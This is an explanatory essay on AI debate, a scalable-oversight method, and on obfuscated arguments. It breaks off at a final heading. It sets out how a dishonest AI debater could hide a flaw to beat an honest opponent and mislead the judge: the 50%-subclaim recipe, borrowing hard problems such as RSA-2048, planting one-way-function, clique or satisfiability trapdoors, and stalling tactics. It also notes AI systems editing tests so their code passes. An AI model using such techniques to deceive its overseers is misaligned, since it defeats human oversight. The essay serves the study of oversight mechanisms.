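# The computational cost of building hard-to-refute falsehoods in AI debate

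## What is an obfuscated argument, and which costs are in dispute?

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, normally a human, rewards one of them. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback on work too complex for people to check directly. The best-known difficulty with debate is the obfuscated argument, an argument for a false conclusion that both debaters can know is wrong, although neither can feasibly find the wrong step. If such arguments take little computation to make, a dishonest debater can win debates it ought to lose. But if making one takes about as much computation as solving the problem that conceals its flaw, an equally able opponent should be able to find the flaw.

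*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of work that needs such oversight. An AI agent carries out a social science research project and hands over a paper with its code. It has made dozens of choices that its instructions didn't specify. For instance, it may have computed statistics for hundreds of subgroups and reported the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole product, but might easily judge one disputed choice if a second AI system pointed to it.

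### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, set out the basic rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and the debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so a well-trained debater will argue for a falsehood only if doing so wins. After training, the user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

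"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments and leaves out nearly everything else relevant to the choice (the beaches, the month, Hawaii). A judge can trust that line only by assuming that each debater raised the best objection available. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, made the same point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that a single transcript proves little unless training has already taught the losing side to object well.

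Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Long arguments call for recursive debate. One debater supports a claim with several subclaims, smaller claims that would jointly establish it. The opponent challenges one subclaim, the first debater breaks that one down in turn, and so on until the judge can decide the last subclaim directly. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her total, so she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that the upper half holds only 10, so he challenges that half. Alice then claims 6 from 51 to 75, which is correct, and 5 from 76 to 100, which is one too many. Within a few more rounds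 she is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge, who has only needed addition until then, finds that 91 is 7 times 13.

Bob can play this way because he can count the primes in each half and see which total is wrong. Neither he nor Alice could do this if the range ended at a number hundreds of digits long. Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorem about which questions debate can settle by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

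When people tried the game, they first found a different weakness, which was that the dishonest side often escaped refutation by using ambiguous terms. In a physics question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air in one subclaim and the ice alone in the next, and a judge who looked at one subclaim at a time would miss the shift. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) addresses this with cross-examination. A copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which reading would be convenient. If it sticks to one reading, some subclaim is false under that reading, and the opponent can attack that subclaim. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

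### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination does not help when every statement is clear but the debater who made them does not know which one is false, because a copy of that debater does not know either. Barnes and Christiano could not fix this case. In an obfuscated argument, as they define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are bad. A small number of bad steps makes the argument invalid, and the argument is too large for a simple search to find one. The honest debater can say only that each particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

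An argument that splits in two at every level for 20 levels ends in about a million final subclaims. If exactly one of them is false and the honest debater has to guess at each fork, the honest debater will reach the false one about once in a million attempts. Every other time, the judge examines a true subclaim, correctly accepts it, and gives the win to the dishonest debater.

The judge can't simply distrust every argument in which the opponent reports an error it cannot locate, because a dishonest debater can report the same thing about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long, complicated chain of reasoning that one debater calls reliable and the other insists contains a mistake, and almost any step the judge inspects turns out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano add that the tactic works only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have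 found a flaw in the honest argument had there been one. If the honest debater can show this, the opponent's failure to name a faulty step is evidence that the argument is sound, and the tactic no longer works.

### Building, knowing and locating

Calling a lie "cheap" or "hard to refute" conflates three amounts of computation. The building cost is the computation needed to produce the false argument. The knowing cost is the computation needed to learn, by any route, that its conclusion is false. The locating cost is the computation needed to find a wrong step in it. Programmers often see a gap between knowing and locating, since a failed test can show in seconds that a program is wrong, while finding the faulty line can take days. The gap can be far wider in arithmetic, where a quick test can establish that a number is not prime without revealing any of the smaller numbers that divide it.

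| Building | Knowing | Locating | What happens in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The honest debater points to the wrong step and wins. |
| Low | High | High | Neither debater can tell that the conclusion is false. |
| High | Low | High | A debater with limited computing power cannot produce the argument. |
| Low | Low | High | The argument is obfuscated: the honest debater knows the truth and loses anyway. |

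A high knowing cost is not a failure of debate. Barnes and Christiano want a mechanism that brings out whatever a model knows, and in this case the model does not know the answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. The dispute is mostly about the building cost, and whether it can stay low while the locating cost is high.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues came close to distinguishing between knowing that an argument is flawed and locating the flaw. They suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes, and said this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Reading an opponent's activations would reveal where a flaw is only if the opponent had located it. They also assumed that the debaters were roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger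 liar may win whatever the rules are.

Theorists define "low" and "high" precisely using complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, and counts as efficient, if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If an algorithm takes n² steps on a problem of size n, doubling n multiplies the work by four, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding just one to n doubles the work, and even fairly small problems are soon beyond any computer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions this measure, arguing that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned, and that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that theorists class as intractable. If that is right, running time measures only part of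 what it takes to build or find a flaw.

The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. When the judge consults it, an actual person has to give a rating, and only these queries count towards the human cost.

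A debate protocol, the set of rules for a debate, should guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater can successfully defend a true claim whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest debater can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest side to win with a probability safely above one half, and to do so in limited time against an opponent with unlimited time. They regard this as the formal version of the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to have both guarantees, because a judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw gives up soundness, while a judge who acts on every doubt that nobody can tie to a specific step gives up completeness.

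### Can a debater hide a flaw for free?

Barnes and Christiano lean towards yes, because they think the builder never needs to know where the error lies. It only needs to keep choosing subclaims that could well be true and that sound like ones an honest debater would use. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take those human debates as a sign that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training may drift towards it by itself. This relies heavily on thin evidence. Barnes told Filan that her group had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. Its members had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at writing them with practice.

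The contrary view holds that a hard-to-find flaw needs special structure, which either takes a lot of computation to produce or makes the argument recognizable as obfuscated. The standard example, an argument that some hard-to-factor number has no factors, fits this view fairly well. Barnes and Christiano did not expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. A judge could learn that finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number, and could then reject arguments like the factoring one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, tries to turn this into a rule. The second debater constructs subproblems related to those in the first debater's argument, in a way that gives it the solutions in advance, and challenges the first debater to solve them. If the first debater fails, the judge has reason to think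 that its subclaims were guesses. The essay presents this as a hope and describes cases where it succeeds and cases where it does not.

Outside mathematics, obfuscated arguments are harder to recognize by their structure. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. They may look nothing like the reasoning that convinced the debater, because an expert who relies on intuition has to give explicit steps that a layperson can follow instead. Barnes said that in mechanics an argument might seem fishy to her because reasoning from energy is usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A debater who finds the opponent's argument suspicious still has to explain why to the judge.

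Barnes and Christiano concluded that if hiding flaws takes no extra computation, a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would expose the error. Such an argument must be either short enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### What training would reward

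Obfuscated arguments matter in practice because training rewards whichever debater wins. AI systems already learn quickly to use tricks that earn reward. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured programming exercises, these systems often edit the tests so that their code always passes. If obfuscated arguments reliably beat honest opponents, self-play will teach a model to produce them, and no amount of practice will teach the other side to find flaws that are infeasible to find. The problem would continue after training, because under the 2023 scheme people trust the first debater's output as long as the second points out no flaw. A model that had learned to win by obfuscation would fit an example of misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy: a system whose confident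 answers withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are incorrect.

Researchers now use debate to generate rewards for real models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a weaker AI judge's verdicts to train a model through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its authors think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will by default learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses unless the designers restrict what the debaters may do. A stronger judge might fix that problem, but it would not change the cost of locating the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

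## How can a debater build a false argument without knowing where it fails?

Factoring gives the simplest example of an argument that takes almost no computation to build and a great deal to refute. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number (2,048 bits) that the company RSA published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which the company kept secret. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate in which the dishonest debater claims that this number has no prime factors. It offers two subclaims, that no prime factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger, and chooses X so that both look equally doubtful. When the opponent challenges one of them, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves.

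### Knowing that a factor exists without finding it

An ordinary laptop can show in well under a second that the answer is wrong. The usual method is the Miller-Rabin test, which relies on two facts about a prime number N. Dividing aᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1 for any positive whole number a smaller than N. Only two remainders, 1 and N − 1, leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by N. To test N, the computer halves N − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then picks a at random, finds the remainder when aᵈ is divided by N, and keeps squaring until the exponent is half of N − 1. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1. If neither happens, N is not prime.

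Testing 77 with a = 2 starts by halving 76 twice, which gives 19. Dividing 2¹⁹ by 77 leaves a remainder of 72, and dividing 72² by 77 leaves 25. If 77 were prime, the first remainder would be 1 or one of the two would be 76. So 77 is not prime, but neither remainder reveals its factors, 7 and 11.

This test never labels a prime number composite. It can miss a composite number, but at least three quarters of the possible values of *a* detect one, so the chance that a composite number passes with 40 random values is below one in 10²⁴. For RSA-2048, each value takes a few thousand multiplications, so the computation needed to know whether the number is prime is negligible.

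An honest debater has almost no chance of finding the interval where the argument fails by guessing. The smaller of the two primes lies below the square root of RSA-2048, which is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, and narrowing a range of that size to a single number takes about 1,024 halvings. A debater who guesses at every halving reaches the factor with a probability near 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Even one who chose the right half nine times in ten would reach it only about once in 10⁴⁷ debates. In nearly all the others, the judge divides RSA-2048 by some number, gets a remainder, and correctly agrees that the number is not a factor.

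Anyone with a method that always chose the right half could factor the number by running the method 1,024 times and reading off the prime. The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the two subclaims must be wrong.

### What finding the factor would cost in late 2026

Guessing is not the best way to look for the factor. The honest debater can try to factor the number before the debate starts, and the cost of doing so is the real locating cost. The fastest method in common use is the general number field sieve. Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, gives its running time for a number N as roughly

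exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

For a 2,048-bit number, this comes to about 2¹¹⁷ steps. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴, but the formula still grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length, so the sieve does not count as efficient.

The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors and dates the result to September 19, 2026. Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor). The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1 and estimated that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or around a trillion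 GPU-years. This estimate comes from the formula for the sieve's running time and leaves out practical obstacles such as memory, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Theoretical work on factoring also advanced in the fall of 2026, but it did not produce a faster practical method. A paper in Google's research repository proves a running time of the same general form as the sieve's without relying on any unproven conjecture, but Cook notes that the new algorithm is slower. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a method using no randomness can factor N in fewer steps than any fixed power of N, such as N^(1/100), once N is large enough. The best earlier bound of this type was about N^(1/5). Efficiency would still require a bound that is a power of N's length, which is far smaller than a power of N.

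Kovacs (2026) reports progress in attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, but 2,048-bit keys remain secure. At the end of November, rumors spread of a much larger codebreaking breakthrough. The rumored breakthrough was actually a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption.

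However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A debater with a large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 efficiently with Shor's algorithm, name the correct interval at every fork, and win. The argument is obfuscated only for debaters who have neither such a machine nor some undiscovered shortcut.

### Who paid for the hardness

Almost all of the difficulty that protects the dishonest debater's argument was already in the question. Someone at RSA created it by choosing two primes and multiplying them, which takes a computer a few seconds. The same trick would fail on most numbers, because about 92% of whole numbers have a prime factor below 1,000, which an opponent would find at once by trying the small primes in turn. If a question lacked this protection, the debater would have to add it, perhaps with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.

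The example therefore shows that building a false argument can take little computation when someone else has supplied a hard problem that suits the lie. It does not settle whether hiding a flaw takes little computation in general. Barnes and Christiano did not regard the underlying worry as new. Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best play in a debate can be too hard for the debaters to compute, in which case debate may fail. (Barnes and Christiano link to a document on this, but one of their readers found it was private.) Barnes and Christiano add, from debates between people, that a dishonest debater can often create such a situation in plain language, on a question that no cryptographer designed.

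### The physics debates

In the set-up Barnes described to Filan, people who knew a good deal of physics argued over the answers to physics problems, and crowdworkers who knew little physics judged them. Many of the first judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the group began accepting only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. It wanted careful judges who would still find the debated problems hard. Another participant, who did not see the debate, settled disputes about what a problem's wording meant.

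Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters needed a substitute for cross-examination. In one version, a debater surprised by the opponent's answer about a term could go back to where the term first came up and continue the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement answered for the debater who had made it.

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions beneath it are supposed to establish its own dishonest answer. The tree has a flaw if at some point they fail to do so, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except checking every point, and at the early forks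 it was unclear which half contained it.

They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. Each tree already had around 30 points with less than half of it filled in, and the largest disagreement over any final subclaim was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

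A small chance of error in each subclaim compounds over a long argument. If an argument needs 30 subclaims to hold, and each independently has a 96% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of holding. A dishonest debater can therefore reject a sound conclusion while granting that every step is very likely correct. If the 30-step argument is instead the dishonest debater's and contains a single error that nobody can locate, an honest opponent will rate each step about 97% likely to be true, so the judge hears nearly the same probabilities whichever side is lying.

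The physics debates give limited evidence about how much work it takes to build or refute such arguments. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often such trees won, how long they took to write, or how long a fresh expert would need to find the error. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried, the reply was that nobody had done this systematically. The trees illustrate how an argument can spread doubt evenly over its parts, but handwritten trees are small enough for a patient opponent to read in full, so finding the flaw would be tedious rather than computationally infeasible. The technique's value was even less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because the dishonest side already had simpler tactics, such as ambiguity and drawing attention away from its weak points.

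### A recipe that needs no knowledge of the flaw

In Barnes and Christiano's procedure, the debater starts with an answer it has to defend, whether or not the answer is true. It looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps to support the answer. It must also sound like something an honest debater would use. The debater then asserts the subclaim and the inference from it to the answer, and repeats the procedure as the argument goes deeper.

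A 50% chance that the subclaim is true gives the opponent as little guidance as possible about which step to attack. When the answer is wrong, a true subclaim means that the inference is faulty. If the subclaim were 90% likely to be true, the opponent would attack the inference and usually be right. If it were 10% likely, the opponent would attack the subclaim. At 50%, either choice is equally likely to be right.

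Suppose a debate about a wrong answer lasts ten rounds, and the dishonest debater introduces one new subclaim in each. The opponent has a 50% chance of attacking the faulty half in the first round, and the same chance in each later round if it has attacked the faulty half every time so far. It therefore follows the error through all ten rounds in about 1 in 1,024 debates. Yet on average five of the ten subclaims are false, and the chance that all ten are true is also only 1 in 1,024.

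An argument with five false subclaims out of ten can be hard to refute, even though an opponent who picked one at random would hit a false one half the time. The subclaim would still be too complex to decide directly, so neither the opponent nor the judge would know it was false, and the dishonest debater could defend it by following the recipe again. The unchallenged false subclaims also help the dishonest debater, because under Barnes and Christiano's rules both debaters answer each new subquestion on the assumption that the earlier answers in the same argument are true. After many rounds, a dishonest debater either happens to be defending a true claim or has collected enough useful false assumptions to defend a false one easily.

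Their version in formal logic makes this exact. Call the false answer F, and let A be any proposition with even odds of being true. The debater claims A, and claims that A implies F. In formal logic an implication with a false premise counts as true, so exactly one of these claims is false: the implication if A is true, and A itself if A is false. To defend A, the debater introduces another proposition, B, and makes two claims:

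- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A is true.

It defends the implication from A to F in the same way, with a third proposition, C. Exactly one of the four claims now at the bottom of the argument is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of this on every branch give 1,024 final claims built from 1,023 propositions. About half of the propositions are false, but only one of the final claims is. Most of the false propositions appear in the premises of true implications. An opponent who chooses the wrong branch even once can't find the false claim, because every claim below that point is true.

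The recipe works only if the opponent is ignorant about nearly every subclaim and the argument leads to claims that the judge can decide. If five subclaims are false and the opponent has an independent 20% chance of being able to expose each, it will expose at least one about two times in three. Factoring meets the second condition because the argument about intervals ends in one division. The logical version doesn't, because deciding whether B implies A is no simpler than deciding whether A is true. On a real question, a dishonest debater has to find subclaims that get simpler as the debate goes on but stay uncertain until the last round, and the recipe doesn't guarantee that such subclaims exist.

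### Why questioning a saved copy does not help

Cross-examination catches shifts in meaning, but every claim in the factoring debate is precise from the start. A saved copy of the debater cannot identify the factor either, so it will consistently deny that there is one in any interval the opponent asks about, whichever branch the debate follows.

This failure greatly reduces what debate can do in theory. If debaters had unlimited computing power, cross-examination would let debate settle questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long, provided that a person could understand each step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with efficient debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and for a judge with random numbers to check. A reader suggested that both sides write down their full arguments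 at the start and then quote from each other's text. According to the reply, this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down.

### Winning by using up the judge's patience

A dishonest debater may also be able to win with little computation by stalling, even against an opponent who knows everything. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a simple model of this. The world in the model is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question asks for the value of some function f of these features. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature. The judge knows the probability of every possible world, updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, and hears a fixed number of arguments from each side.

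Suppose the true value of f is 1 and the dishonest debater has answered 0. Kovařík and Carey alter the question by multiplying f by a second function, S(x, y), where x and y are two features that f ignores. S is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise. Since x is almost certain not to be exactly 1, the change doesn't affect the judge's initial estimate. But in this world, x and y both happen to be 1. When the dishonest debater reveals x, the judge's estimate drops to 0, because y is also almost certain not to be exactly 1. The honest debater then has to use an argument to reveal y, which restores the estimate.

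A small change to S gives the dishonest debater an advantage. The function can require several features to be 1 before it cancels the alarm, so the honest debater might need three arguments to answer one. If each debater has ten arguments, four such alarms require twelve replies, and the judge stops listening before the honest debater can correct the wrong belief.

Every argument in this debate is true, and the honest debater knows exactly what to say but lacks the time to say it. Longer debates solve this problem, because Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins once each side has enough arguments to reveal every feature that bears on the answer. They also suggest reversing the speaking order as a check, since a large change in the result is a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. Neither measure would help much with RSA-2048, because the honest debater would have nothing to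 reveal in the extra rounds and the dishonest side would win whoever spoke first.

### Is factoring a special case?

Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to reject arguments like the factoring one. They were less confident about arguments with a less distinctive form, and noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

Barnes was more hopeful about this question in the discussion that followed *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* in 2024. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many final claims. Barnes wrote that this happens to be easy with primes but may be "often knowably hard". If so, a judge could learn which subjects to be suspicious in. Barnes proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself, to see whether something prevents it. One likely obstacle is that an opponent can repeat each step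 of the test and find the first one that gives a different result.

Barnes also saw a difficulty in the fact that much of what a model knows may come from having seen many relevant examples in training, since a debater who cites those examples gives the judge no chain of steps to check. But Barnes thought that a liar might find it hard to go long without contradicting itself, even in one of the worst cases, where a model translates a language it learned only from text in that language.

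The reply to Barnes distinguished factoring from a weaker and much more common form of obfuscation. When the task is to find the best answer, a debater can offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would probably find a better one. An opponent with more computing time can find the improvement, and the judge can test the result by giving the extra time to each side in turn and seeing whether the answer flips. Factoring allows no such gradual progress. An opponent who has ruled out a trillion divisors is practically as far from the factor as it was at the start. To dismiss obfuscated arguments in general, someone would have to show that problems with so wide a gap between having nothing and having the answer always have some extra structure that an honest debater can exploit.

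## Can a hard-to-find flaw be planted cheaply?

In the factoring example, a company had already produced a number that was hard to factor, and the dishonest debater only had to use it. A debater could also create its own hard problem. Encryption relies on problems that take a fraction of a second to produce and that an eavesdropper cannot solve. A debater could use the same cryptographic tools to hide a flaw, provided it could connect the hard problem to the question under debate.

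### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Formally, a function f on strings of bits is one-way if some efficient algorithm computes it and every efficient algorithm A, including those that use random numbers, satisfies

Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ

for every fixed power c, once n is large enough. Here x is a string of n random bits. A receives the output f(x) and succeeds if it finds any input with that output, whether or not it is x. The inequality means that A's chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

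Because x is random, the definition concerns average-case hardness (being hard on typical inputs), not worst-case hardness (being hard on at least some inputs). A one-way function can therefore have some outputs that are easy to invert. Suppose someone alters f so that it maps one published input to a published output. Anyone can now invert that output, but a random x equals the published input with probability only 2⁻ⁿ, so the altered function is still one-way. A debater who wants a hard problem therefore has to draw its secret at random.

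Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Such a proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether efficient algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions they can check. Candidate one-way functions include multiplying two large random primes, and raising a fixed number to a secret power and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

### A falsehood that takes one evaluation to make

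A debater can make a false claim by picking a random input w, computing y = f(w) and asserting that no input gives y. It defends this claim one range of inputs at a time, as in the factoring debate.

As a small example, dividing 2^1 through 2^10 by the prime 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. The debater picks the exponent 6, gets 9, and claims that no exponent leaves a remainder of 9. This claim splits into a true subclaim about exponents 1 to 5 and a false one about exponents 6 to 10. The prime is so small that the opponent can try all ten exponents.

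A 128-bit input has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values. The dishonest debater evaluates f once. An opponent who checked a billion billion inputs per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The fastest way to invert a one-way function may be much faster than trying every input. The definition allows a function that takes about n^(log₂ n) steps to invert, since this grows faster than any fixed power of n. At n = 128, that is 128⁷, or about 560 trillion steps, which a desktop computer could finish in roughly a week. A one-way function guarantees a wide gap between the work of building a flaw and the work of locating it only for large enough n, and the definition does not specify how large.

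How much computation it takes to recognize that the claim is false depends on the function. In the example with 11, the honest debater can tell at once, because the powers of 2 produce every remainder from 1 to 10. It can also prove to the judge that the claim is false, which gives the judge good reason to reject the argument by ranges.

A dishonest debater can avoid this by choosing a function with longer outputs. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into one that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. If n is 128, at most one in 2¹²⁸ of the possible 256-bit strings is an output, so the claim that no input gives y would be true for almost every choice of y. The debater who computed y from w knows that the claim is false for this y, but the opponent can't tell. This is not strictly an obfuscated argument, because the opponent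 would need a lot of computation even to learn that the claim is false.

### Planted cliques

A planted instance is a problem that someone generates together with a hidden solution. The most studied example uses a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines joining some pairs. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined. The planter takes n vertices, flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to join it, then picks k vertices at random and joins every pair among them.

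In a random graph, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members, so with a million vertices it has no more than about 40. A clique of 100 would almost certainly have been planted. Planting one adds only about 2,500 lines to the roughly 250 billion already there, because about half of its 4,950 pairs were joined by chance. The planter can then claim that the graph contains no clique of 100, and defend the claim by dividing up the places where one could be.

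The clique is harder to find when k is small compared with the square root of n, which is 1,000 here. Joining the clique gives each member about k/2 extra neighbors, but the number of neighbors already varies among vertices with a standard deviation of √n/2, or 500. A clique of 10,000 gives each member about 5,000 extra neighbors, so an opponent can find the members by listing the vertices with the most neighbors. A clique of 100 adds only about 50, which is too few to reveal the members this way.

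More sophisticated methods find cliques somewhat smaller than √n, and they keep improving. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a method that can find a clique of 200 among a million vertices in about n^3.25 steps, where the best earlier bound was n⁴. Ignoring constants and other small factors, this cuts the search from 10²⁴ steps to about 3 × 10¹⁹. Finding a clique of 100 takes about n^4.2 steps, or roughly 10²⁵. The planter needed about 5 × 10¹¹ coin flips to make the graph, so finding the clique of 100 takes the opponent tens of trillions of times as much work, though a very large computer might still manage it.

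Halving the clique's size adds about one to the exponent. If k grows more slowly than √n, for example as n^0.4, the exponent keeps rising with n and these methods stop being efficient. According to the planted clique conjecture, no efficient method can detect such a clique (the knowing cost) or recover its members (the locating cost). If the conjecture is right, an honest opponent can't do either efficiently.

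Mathematicians have proved how large natural cliques are, that exhaustive search can find any clique clearly larger than these, and that efficient algorithms work once k is of order √n. The hardness in between is a conjecture, supported by decades without an efficient algorithm and by proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. One family consists of tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the graph's connections, such as counts of small patterns. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) reports that a strengthened conjecture about how well these polynomials match efficient algorithms in general is false as originally stated, even for planted clique. This weakens a general argument for believing that no efficient algorithm can find the clique, though it does not provide such an algorithm.

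### Planted satisfiability

Satisfiability is a puzzle about true-or-false variables. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₉ is true", and the solver must choose values that meet at least one condition in every clause. A planter first picks random values, then draws random clauses and discards the roughly one in eight that those values violate. It then falsely claims that no values satisfy every clause. In a debate, it splits this claim into two, one for x₁ true and one for x₁ false, and then does the same with the next variable.

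This simple recipe reveals the hidden values. Each of a clause's three alternatives can agree or disagree with them, which gives eight patterns, and the planter removes the one in which all three disagree. Across the remaining seven, each alternative agrees with the hidden values four times out of seven. With 1,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, each variable appears about 300 times, and roughly 171 of those appearances point to its hidden value. An opponent who gives each variable the value that most of its appearances point to will get about 99% of them right, and can usually correct the rest.

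The planter can remove the bias by keeping only clauses in which an odd number of alternatives agree with the hidden values. Each variable then appears equally often negated and unnegated. But every clause also becomes an equation about whether a sum is odd or even, and the opponent can solve these equations together by the standard elimination method for linear equations. Safer recipes balance the appearances without producing such simple equations. Researchers conjecture that some of them resist every efficient algorithm when there are not too many clauses, but nobody has proved it. Planting a solution takes little computation, but the planter must choose the recipe carefully to avoid leaving a trace the opponent can use.

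### Planters and borrowers

A planter creates the hard problem and holds its trapdoor, the secret that makes the problem easy (the input w, the members of the clique, or the hidden values). A borrower uses a hard problem already in the question and knows no more than its opponent about where the flaw is.

Most descriptions of obfuscated arguments, including those in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and by Shah and colleagues, assume that neither debater can find the flaw. They therefore cover borrowers but not planters, who know where the flaw is. A planter's argument does fit the broader complaint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that an efficient dishonest strategy can force the honest side to solve an intractable problem.

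A planter is easier to catch than a borrower in one respect, because only the planter has a secret to hide, w. If opponents could read each other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested, they might find w while the planter still held it.

A planter also has little reason to lie about the hard problem itself, because a debater who knows w can win that debate by saying that an input exists and letting the judge evaluate f(w). Planting helps a dishonest debater only when the false claim about y supports a false answer to some other question.

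In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, neither debater chooses the question. A debater who relies on an existing hard problem therefore needs a lucky question, such as one that depends on factoring RSA-2048 rather than 91. A debater who plants a flaw needs something it can make itself, such as a program, a design or its own chain of subclaims. Honest debaters can plant problems too, as in the 2024 proposal to expose guesswork with subproblems that the challenger has already solved.

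### Five possible worlds

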